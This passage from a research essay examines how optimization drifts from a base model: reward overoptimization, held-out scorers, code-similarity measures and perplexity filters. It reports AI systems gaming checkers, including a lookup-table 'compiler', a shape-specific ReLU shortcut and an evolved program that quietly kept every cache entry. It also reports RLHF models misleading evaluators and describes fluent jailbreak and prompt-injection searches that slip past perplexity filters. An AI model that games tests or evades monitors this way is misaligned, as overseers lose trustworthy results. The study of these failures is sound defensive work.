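reinforcement learning: d (α − β ln d)

The fitted constant α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit fades. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If α were 0.6 and β were 0.15, the gain would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

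Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the search to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new gold scores well. They found no satisfactory curve for the proxy scores.

Larger proxies did better, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than expected. With 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap was almost the same too.

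These curves average over many prompts, and results on single prompts are far more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

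Even average true quality under best-of-n can rise, fall and rise again as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that this average has at most one turning point, for any bounded measure of quality. The theorem is correct if quality turns at most once as the score rises, but not in general. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of a model's kernels are broken, the next 40% are good, and the top 10% exploit the checker, except for the top 0.01%, which are good. Best-of-3 then returns a good kernel 60% of the time, best-of-65 less than 1% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always. An engineer who measures the gap for small n therefore cannot safely extrapolate to large n.

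### Why KL divergence misleads across methods

The gold score rose and then fell over a far larger range of KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the previous step changed, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the score or true quality, while a very small but well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially.

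Newer experiments confirm that some methods diverge further than others for the same gain in score. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average score possible at each divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n stayed close to this limit for n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain at every divergence tested. These results concern the score that the methods optimized, not a separate measure of true quality.

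Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as an alternative axis. When they plotted the gold score against it, the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two scores at first but later reached a higher gold score.

KL divergence remains useful within a single method. When Gao and colleagues penalized divergence during reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on the divergence reached, not on the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in three methods that train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. As divergence grew, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human ones more often at first, then less often. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these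 results well, but a curve of the best-of-n form fitted them about equally well.

Scores from different proxies are not comparable, which also makes the proxy score a weak common axis. A reward model is trained only to score better answers higher, so adding 10 to all its scores doesn't change how it ranks them. Gao and colleagues had to shift each reward model's scores so that the base model averaged zero, and they used gold scores to rescale the proxies. Without a gold model, a score of 2 from one proxy may represent more optimization than a score of 5 from another. The gap has the same problem, since subtracting a pass rate from a speedup gives a meaningless number.

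### Noise alone cannot make quality fall

The gap can grow without outputs getting worse. The clearest example is regressional Goodhart, where M = G + ε. As before, quality G and noise ε are independent and normally distributed around zero, but their variances, σ² and τ², may now differ. Let k = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The covariance of G with M is σ². The covariance of kM with M is k(σ² + τ²), which is also σ². The difference G − kM is therefore uncorrelated with M, and for normally distributed variables this means it is independent of M. Its average is zero whatever the score, so

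E[G | M = m] = k m = m σ²/(σ² + τ²)

Each additional point of score brings k points of quality and 1 − k points of noise. If k is 3/4, raising the average score from 4 to 8 doubles both the average quality, from 3 to 6, and the gap, from 1 to 2. Because k is always positive, no amount of selection on such a score can lower average quality.

Gao and colleagues prove the same formula and show that it holds approximately when the noise is confined to a narrow range rather than normally distributed. Their gold scores did fall, so they infer that something other than this noise was involved. They mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They think β mainly reflects this failure, while noise explains why α is smaller than the proxy score's initial slope. This is plausible, but two fitted constants cannot establish what caused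 the curve's shape. The formula also fails when large errors are common enough, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that optimizing a score with such heavy-tailed errors may not raise true quality at all.

Stronger selection magnifies the effect of any error. In the tilted distribution, an output that the score overrates by one point gains an extra factor of e^(1/λ) over a correctly scored one, which is about 7 for λ = 0.5 and 55 for λ = 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive from this an exact expression for the true quality lost by tilting toward a proxy instead of the gold score. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that in reinforcement learning some disagreements between proxy and true reward hardly affect the outcome and others help increase true reward.

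### How much divergence the data can support

A proxy trained on more preference data should withstand more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true qualities of all possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses, and the search may diverge from the base model by at most K nats. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

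σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

When K is the smaller term, this is the familiar limit on how much a given divergence can raise an average. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of the rest, so even a perfect search can only pick the best of those 2pM.

Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a divergence budget of about ln(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, the data term is 6.4 nats, and doubling it would take about 600 times as many comparisons. Since p is an idealized quantity that nobody can measure for a real prompt, the theory is more useful for judging how the budget should grow than for setting its exact size.

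They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than the square root of ln M when the labels were noisy. The advantage of the square root of ln M was clearer with the two larger proxies.

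The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. In the proofs that the gain is achievable, the proxy is the exact average of true quality given the data. Its average over the search's outputs then equals their average true quality, so there is no gap, and exceeding the budget adds divergence with no benefit or harm. Real proxies misjudge responses unlike those in their training data. The budget of ln(pM) is better understood as the point beyond which more drift cannot help. A real proxy may start to do harm before or after that point.

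### The missing judge

The most serious objection to this view is that measuring the gap requires a reliable judge. If such a judge could score every output, the search could use it as the score and there would be no gap to measure. A judge that can score only a sample is still useful. Khalaf and colleagues use one to score a sample of outputs once, then calculate the n at which true quality peaks. But where no reliable judge exists, nobody can measure the gap, and those are the cases in which a badly specified goal is most dangerous.

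A gold model does not remove this problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the related point that reward models learn what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them. In the riddle experiment, the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, so by its standard best-of-30,000 had found the better answer.

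Errors that the proxy and the gold model share are harder to detect, because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose the proxy's score is the sum of true quality, an error that the gold model also makes, and an error of the proxy's own. If all three are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, an answer that the proxy scores at 6 has an average true quality of 2. The gold model scores it at 4 on average, because the gold score includes the shared error. The measured gap is therefore 2, but the real gap is 4. Stronger selection increases the shared error as fast as it increases the measured gap.

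Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging many reward models brings the result closer to what the gold score would give, but their proof assumes that the models are right on average, and they leave systematic bias to future work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. By the standard formula, the panel is worth

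10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than five. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this inflates results: a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

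### Held-out scorers and human audits

A partial remedy is to keep one scorer out of the search and use it only on the results. Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on their hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler but instead produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored results. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

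A large gap does not always indicate such an exploit. A database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts worked separately but not together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not in itself evidence of cheating. On this view, it does not matter whether the program cheated, since the designer did not get a working program either way. A small gap is harder to interpret, because hidden tests are also finite and, as Zhao and colleagues note, cannot prove a program correct.

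When no program can test an answer, researchers use other language models as the held-out scorer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the scorer used in training with a panel of three leading models from different companies, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The paper calls this panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". The panel also applies the training scorer's criteria, so the comparison cannot reveal flaws in those criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) avoids this problem by giving two outside judges a reference answer but no criteria. In both designs, the scoring models may still miss the same flaws in an answer.

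People make different mistakes from models, which is a good reason to include them as evaluators, but optimization can exploit human weaknesses too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward led models to persuade evaluators of wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, human approval and the rate of wrongly approved answers rose much less. Even without training, a search that scores answers by how convincing they are could select answers that exploit the same weakness.

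Human audits are more dependable when the auditor can see how an output earned its score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used an automatic rule to flag programs that tampered with the test program's exit code or configuration. Manual inspection of 400 flagged programs found no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. The audit covered only flagged programs, so it doesn't show how many exploits the rule missed.

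## The view that drift is a change of strategy

The fifth view defines drift by method, which is what an auditor wants to know when reading a suspicious kernel. A search has drifted if its outputs solve the task, or appear to solve it, in a way that the base model seldom would. Detecting this requires some way of deciding whether two programs use the same method, but it doesn't require a judge of true quality. Wording that doesn't change what a program does should not affect the result.

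### Different text, same behavior, and the reverse

Both of these Python functions compute ReLU, although they share little beyond the words and punctuation that almost any Python function contains:

```python
def relu(x):
    return torch.clamp(x, min=0)

def positive_part(values):
    return (values + abs(values)) / 2
```

The next function adds two lines to the first one:

```python
def relu(x):
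    if x.shape == (4096, 4096):
        return x
    return torch.clamp(x, min=0)
```

Like GPT-5.5's shortcut, this function passes a checker that tests only positive inputs of this shape. The code is short and fluent, and a reader could mistake the special case for an optimization.

If someone could sort every output into a strategy z, KL divergence would apply to strategies as well as to texts:

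KL(strategies) = Σ s(z) ln [ s(z) / p(z) ]

Here s(z) and p(z) are the shares of search outputs and base samples that use strategy z. By the data processing inequality, the strategy divergence cannot exceed the text divergence, and it can be far smaller. For instance, the search that always returns the same kernel has a text divergence of 122 nats. If nine in ten base samples use the same method as that kernel, the search's strategy divergence is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.1 nats. If the kernel instead uses a shortcut that appears in one in fifty base samples, the strategy divergence is ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats.

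Researchers rarely have such a sorting. They usually start from a measure of the distance between two programs, which can be anything from plain text comparison to expert judgment.

### Comparing text and structure

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The standard algorithm compares two 300-token kernels in about 90,000 elementary steps, which take a fraction of a second. Renaming every variable produces a large distance, but the ReLU shortcut is about a dozen tokens away from the honest function.

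OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, uses a measure that takes even less computation. It compares two programs by their length, number of line breaks and set of characters. *CURIO* (2026) points out that comments and formatting can change this score, while two different programs can get a distance of zero. For example, `argmin` and `argmax` have the same length, so swapping one for the other gives a distance of zero if their letters also occur elsewhere in the program.

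Syntax-tree distance compares the structure of the code after a parser has broken it into nested expressions. The distance in *Harmony Harness* (2026) combines structure with text. It describes each program by its tokens, its lines and the chains of three nested node types in its tree. For each of these sets, the distance between two programs is 1 minus the number of shared elements divided by the number of elements in either. The total is

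D = 0.4 d(tokens) + 0.3 d(tree) + 0.3 d(lines)

Comparing syntax trees also takes little compute, but code that doesn't parse has no tree, and a tree of node types leaves out names and numbers. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, give the example of two programs that plan a route through a set of cities. One uses `argmin` to pick the nearest city each time, and the other uses `argmax` to pick the farthest. The two programs have a syntax-tree similarity of 1.0, the highest possible value.

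Embedding distance uses a neural network to turn each program into a vector (a list of numbers). It compares two programs by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Each program requires one call to a fairly small model. In practice, embeddings depend heavily on wording, though they are supposed to reflect meaning.

### Comparing what programs do

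The simplest behavioral measure is to run two programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The two versions of ReLU above correctly count as equivalent. But on the checker's own inputs, the shortcut also counts as equivalent to a genuine solution, because it passes by returning the right answers there. The difference appears only on inputs that the checker left out.

Comparing outputs also cannot distinguish two methods that reach the same answer, such as two sorting algorithms. Zhang and Lu's measure, BehaveSim, therefore compares the intermediate solutions that each program produces along the way. For two sequences of intermediate solutions X and Y, the similarity is

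1 − DTW(X, Y) / min(|X|, |Y|)

Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns the two sequences in order, allowing one step to match several, and picks the alignment with the smallest total distance. BehaveSim averages the result over many problems and starting points. This takes more work than reading the code, since every program has to run repeatedly and someone has to define what counts as an intermediate solution. BehaveSim also works only for methods that proceed in steps, which excludes a ReLU kernel that fills in its output in one pass.

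Zhang and Lu tested the measures on pairs of programs chosen to separate text, steps and results. The table gives average similarities, with 1 as the maximum.

| Measure | Similar text, different steps, same result | Similar text, different steps and result | Different text, same steps and result | Different text and steps, same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap (BLEU) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
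| Syntax tree | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Embedding (Jina) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Outputs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steps (BehaveSim) | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The third column compares programs that implement the same algorithm in different ways, such as recursive and iterative bubble sort, so a measure of strategy should give its highest scores there. Token overlap, syntax trees and embeddings all score these pairs lower than pairs that look alike but work differently. The test is small, with only three pairs behind each of the first two columns, and BehaveSim's inventors designed it. Even BehaveSim gives the nearest-city and farthest-city programs a similarity of 0.70.

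The most direct approach is to have experts identify the method each program uses. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of people programming with and without a language model, two researchers read the solutions and identified the main strategy of each. They first removed incorrect solutions, because differences caused by errors would have inflated the measured diversity. Reading code this way is too slow for the thousands of programs in an evolutionary run. A language model can do it faster, but its classifications depend on how the prompt defines a different method.

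### How evolutionary systems use novelty

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that combines two of these measures. The system embeds the editable part of each new program and calculates its cosine similarity to the other programs in the same subpopulation. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. If it isn't, the system discards it to avoid running a near-duplicate.

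In an ablation on circle packing, where the task is to fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii, the embedding filter improved results substantially. Adding the model's judgment improved them only slightly more. Lange and colleagues conclude that embedding similarity is already a good proxy for novelty.

Zhang and Lu's results give reason for doubt. With the embedding model in the table, a threshold of 0.95 would flag the typical pair of programs with similar text, even if they worked differently, and would accept the typical rewrite of a known algorithm as new. With another embedding model they tested, all four averages were below 0.95, so the same threshold would have flagged far fewer pairs.

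An independent test found no consistent benefit from such filters. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) added them to twelve simple search procedures on five tasks. They used similarity thresholds of 0.95 and 0.8, with and without a model as judge. The filters generally made the programs more diverse, but on four of the five tasks the unfiltered searches had the best average score or tied for it. On circle packing, the average score was 2.44 without a filter and between 2.04 and 2.34 with one, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

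Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that successive programs in a sequential search became more alike as the run went on, while programs sampled in parallel from an unchanging prompt stayed more varied. The measure compares a search's programs with one another, so greater similarity does not imply low drift. A search can settle on a single method that the base model hardly ever uses. ShinkaEvolve's filter has the same limitation, since it compares each program with earlier programs from the same search. Measuring drift would require the distance from each program to a set of ordinary base samples, and the parallel samples would be suitable.

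The mean distance can also be high when every program in a pool has an exact duplicate. Suppose a pool contains two copies each of two completely different programs. Four of the six pairs have a distance of 1 and the other two have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.67. *Harmony Harness* therefore also reports the average distance from each program to its nearest neighbor, which is zero in this example.

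Behavioral measures may be more useful for guiding a search. Zhang and Lu used BehaveSim to sort programs into subpopulations in FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. On the route-planning task, the gap between the best program found and the best known solution fell from 25.2% to 17.4%, averaged over three runs.

### How far mutation travels without selection

A long evolutionary run might drift simply because each program is a mutation of the last. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this by removing selection. They asked a language model to change a program, and the result became the next program, whatever its quality. Each chain continued for 300 valid mutations. The programs were written in a small language for controlling an agent on a grid, with commands such as "turn left" and "is there a wall ahead". They also reduced each program to a skeleton,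 which keeps the loops and branches but replaces specific actions, directions and conditions with placeholders.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, making 150 chains. The median chain visited about ten skeletons, and 87% of chains visited fewer than twenty, so more than 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure that had already appeared. For comparison, a classical mutation operator that replaces a random part of the program with random code visited about 143 skeletons per chain. This rules out the small language as the cause of the repetition.

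Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs. One chain moved through a series of new programs, then spent most of its 300 steps switching between two.

The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Over 30 repetitions, a request for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 skeletons, about as many as random mutation, while a request for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. Over 300 steps, the small changes mostly reversed or repeated one another instead of adding up. The model mattered too. One chain with Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first skeleton, while one with GPT-5 Mini and reasoning switched on reached 225. The model comparisons used only one chain per model and instruction.

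For most of the instructions tested, the number of mutations is a poor guide to how much the strategy has changed. New programs and skeletons typically became rare after the first 50 to 100 steps. However, the counts measure how many different programs and skeletons a chain visits, not how far they are from the start, so a chain could in principle move far from the start before it begins to repeat itself. The study also covers only one artificial language and looks only at structure. How selection would interact with this tendency remains an open question.

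Searches with selection don't always move far from their starting point either. On ten programming contests, ShinkaEvolve improved another agent's solutions by about 2.3% on average, but the improved programs stayed close to the original algorithms. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which stored information a language model should discard when memory runs short. One run started from a rule based on a single signal, and in 500 iterations it produced nothing that scored above 6.2, when programs needed 45 to pass the first stage. A longer run from another starting point did change strategy. At iteration 1,073, its best program used the same three signals as the researchers' own best rule and scored almost as well.

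### Exploits that a novelty measure would miss

By iteration 1,264, that run had a new best program. It scored 95.6, about the same as a model that discards nothing, because it did in fact discard nothing. The mutation had removed five characters, turning the first of these lines into the second:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

The function `argpartition` reorders the entries so that the k best come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those. Without `[-k:]`, the program returns every entry. Comments in the code marked this function as off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce them. Two of four runs in an earlier experiment had made the same change. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, those two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on the full benchmark.

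Measures of text and structure would have shown almost nothing new here. The edit distance is five characters, and the syntax tree loses one small branch. An embedding filter might well have classified the exploit as a near-duplicate. It could then have discarded the program, or kept it if a model judged the change meaningful. OpenEvolve was already sorting programs by embedding distance during these runs, and this did not prevent the exploit.

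A behavioral measure could have caught the problem, because the number of entries kept jumped from about a sixth of the total to all of them. Poudel and colleagues found the problem in the earlier runs by inspecting the entries that the programs returned. But an engineer who thinks of recording the number of entries kept can simply require it to be correct. Poudel and colleagues fixed the problem this way, without comparing the program to others.

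Some exploits are obvious from the score. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, let coding agents evolve circle packings, for which the best genuine score is about 2.636. Without any safeguard, some programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex scored more than ten billion. In other runs, a second agent read each program and judged whether it solved the problem or exploited the evaluator, not whether its method was new. It rejected 7.8% of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs in one setup and 16.6% in another, but none from a smaller model. These rates depend on the reviewer's accuracy, and each setup ran only twice. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the review led to no better packings than ignoring impossible scores afterward.

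Other exploits involve unfamiliar code. An AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described a program that defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. A syntax-tree measure would probably register the new definition, but it would also register a legitimate one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They encountered exploits, but they also describe a run that began with a simple design and ended with complicated gating and regularization. The evolved programs improved test results less than the researchers had expected. A program's structure can therefore change a lot without the change being a breakthrough or an exploit.

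### The choice of description

The most basic objection to this view is that strategies have no natural boundaries. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) measures novelty differently for each task. For routes, it compares which cities are directly connected, regardless of the starting city. For equations, it compares their values on a fixed set of inputs, and for prompts it uses embeddings. These choices are sensible, but each depends on a judgment about which differences matter. BehaveSim has the same problem. It gives a similarity of only about 0.7 to two programs that explore a tree in the same way, except that one goes left first and the other right first. It gives 0.59 to two packing programs with slightly different numerical settings, although many engineers would call that tuning.

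The strategy divergence depends heavily on how texts are grouped into strategies. For the search that always returns one kernel, it is 122 nats if every distinct text counts as its own strategy. If all passing kernels count as one strategy, and one in fifty base model samples passes, it is 3.9 nats. If all kernels count as one strategy, it is zero. Neither the base model nor the search determines which grouping is correct.

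Even with an agreed grouping, novelty would not show that something had gone wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behavior and argues that the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. One account concerns Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players learn to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and players have since adopted the idea.

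AlphaEvolve has produced both useful discoveries and exploits in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports new constructions of small sets that contain a line in every direction. It also reports programs that exploited a checker by passing its tests at some points, when the function had to be positive everywhere. One of the new constructions, in four dimensions, differs from a known one only within a three-dimensional part of the space. A useful discovery, like a damaging exploit, can therefore be a small departure from earlier work.

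Novelty can still help people decide which programs to read first. Arbor, the system in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), would make this easier because it records the hypothesis behind each attempt and links it to the resulting code. It accepts a program as the new best only if a held-out evaluation confirms the improvement, regardless of the idea's novelty. But a written hypothesis describes what a program is meant to do, and the code may do something else. Zhang and Lu found a route planner in which a bug always set the term for each city's future potential to zero, so the program went to the nearest city each time.

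## Does improbability reveal optimization? The test from perplexity filters

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand and find others with automatic searches. One well-known type of search repeatedly changes a short string of tokens attached to a harmful request, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to comply. After a few hundred rounds, the string usually looks like gibberish, and a language model assigns it a very low probability. Defenders therefore built perplexity filters, which reject prompts that are too improbable.

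Like perplexity filters, the second view of drift assumes that a text shaped by search should look improbable. Ordinary variation in surprisal already makes this assumption doubtful for best-of-n. The filters let us test it on real data, because their designers knew which texts came from a search and counted how many the filters caught.

### Catching gibberish

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two early filters on five open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. The first rejects a prompt if its average surprisal per token exceeds a threshold T. The second applies a threshold to each window of ten tokens. For each filter, they set T to the highest value in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests with no added strings, so every request in the collection passed.

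The search added 20-token strings without regard to fluency. The windowed filter caught essentially all the resulting prompts on every model. The whole-prompt filter did the same on four models and missed 1% on the fifth.

On a standard set of harmless instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with one model to 16% with another. The method did not limit these rates because it set the threshold using harmful requests, not ordinary traffic. Jain and colleagues thought it untenable to reject so many harmless prompts, but suggested that a filter could pass suspicious ones on to other defenses.

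The near-perfect detection rate is also weaker evidence than it looks that improbability reveals optimization. For a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, a string of tokens picked uniformly at random has an expected surprisal of at least ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4 nats per token. A filter would reject that string too, although nobody optimized it. The filter detects that the tokens did not come from a language model or a person writing normally, but it doesn't measure how hard a search selected among them.

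### Ordinary prompts that look worse

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, studied false alarms on a larger scale. They used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of 1,407 prompts from the same kind of search and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the search's prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as theirs. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

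Short texts are harder to judge by perplexity because their average surprisal varies more. Suppose the surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of 3 nats and varies independently from token to token. The average over four tokens then has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the perplexity by about 4.5. Over 100 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.3 nats, a factor of only 1.35. A high perplexity is therefore much more unusual in a long prompt than in a short one, and prompts with an added string are always fairly long.

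Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It scored 94.2% on a metric that penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000. It caught 355 of the 359 usable machine-generated attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

NVIDIA has since added two perplexity checks to NeMo Guardrails, its toolkit for chatbots, according to the company's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*. Both use a larger version of GPT-2 to compute perplexity. One relates a prompt's length to its perplexity, and the other measures the perplexity of the prompt's beginning and end. The sample configuration sets one fixed threshold for each check, regardless of the kind of text.

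*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses a filter based on word-pair counts from a trillion tokens of text instead of a neural network. The filter estimates each token's probability from the previous token alone and examines windows of eight tokens. Its threshold lets 99.9% of natural text through. With this filter in place, searches that ignored fluency succeeded about 1% of the time or less, while searches for fluent prompts succeeded about as often as before.

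Counting pairs of tokens is a very crude model of language, so its success suggests that gibberish is easy to recognize under almost any reference. The choice of reference matters much more for legitimate text. The same filter rejected a large share of prompts in languages other than English. An engineer who judged GPU kernels by their probability under a model of general prose would have the same problem, since an ordinary kernel is improbable as prose. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, likewise warn that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic.

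### When the search writes fluent text

Search that also rewards fluency yields prompts that these filters miss. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how large the difference is for indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to make the model reveal private information. They compared three automatic searches for such instructions. One produced random-looking tokens, and the other two, including a tree search called TAP, produced natural language.

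For the tests on Gemini 1.5, Shi and colleagues set the filter to flag 1% of harmless emails. They also tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0 with the same false-alarm rate, and recorded how often the most successful text from each search still worked. These tests ran the model without the other safeguards in Google's products.

| Search | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Success of the best text against the filter, Gemini 2.0 |
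|---|---|---|---|
| Random-looking tokens | 75% | 69% | 97.8% |
| Actor-critic (natural language) | 0% | 0% | 65.4% |
| TAP (natural language) | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |

The results in the first row are consistent because the columns measure different things. The detection rate is an average over everything the search found, while the last column depends only on the best text that got past the filter. If a filter catches three texts in four, the one it misses may be enough for the search to succeed. The searches in this test got texts past the filter without taking it into account. The same gap between average and best case would affect a monitor for search outputs, because people use only the one output that the search returns.

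TAP is a tree search, which makes it the closest of the three to the searches discussed here. It can query the target model thousands of times, yet the filter caught none of its texts. The perplexity filter therefore failed to detect a large amount of selection.

Two studies from 2026 report similar failures. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of jailbreak attempts in fluent language. The filter flagged none of them at any threshold, although 346 of the attempts succeeded. The paper describes this as a failure of deployment rather than design, because the filter's inventors had said it would not work on prompts written by people.

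*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) covers a case closer to drift. Website owners can rewrite a document so that AI search engines are more likely to select it, while keeping its facts the same. The result is still ordinary prose, even though it was written to raise a score. The paper tested a filter that calculates perplexity with GPT-2 and sets its threshold using 120 unaltered documents. The filter flagged 252 of 5,544 ordinary documents (4.5%) and protected the search engines hardly better than no defense.

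### Looking for a change along the prompt

A more recent detector looks for the point where a prompt changes character. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, record the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at every position. Unlike surprisal, this does not depend directly on which token follows. They subtract the typical entropy of the chatbot's fixed opening instructions and divide by its typical spread, which gives a standardized value Zₜ for each token. They then add the values up:

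Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The total, W, starts at zero and can't fall below it. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. The constant k, zero in the main tests, sets how large a deviation has to be before it counts. With k = 0, a single token with Z = 4 adds 4 to the total, but a few negative values can cancel it. Twenty tokens in a row with Z = 0.5 add 10, although none is remarkable alone, so the method is suited to finding long, mildly unusual passages.

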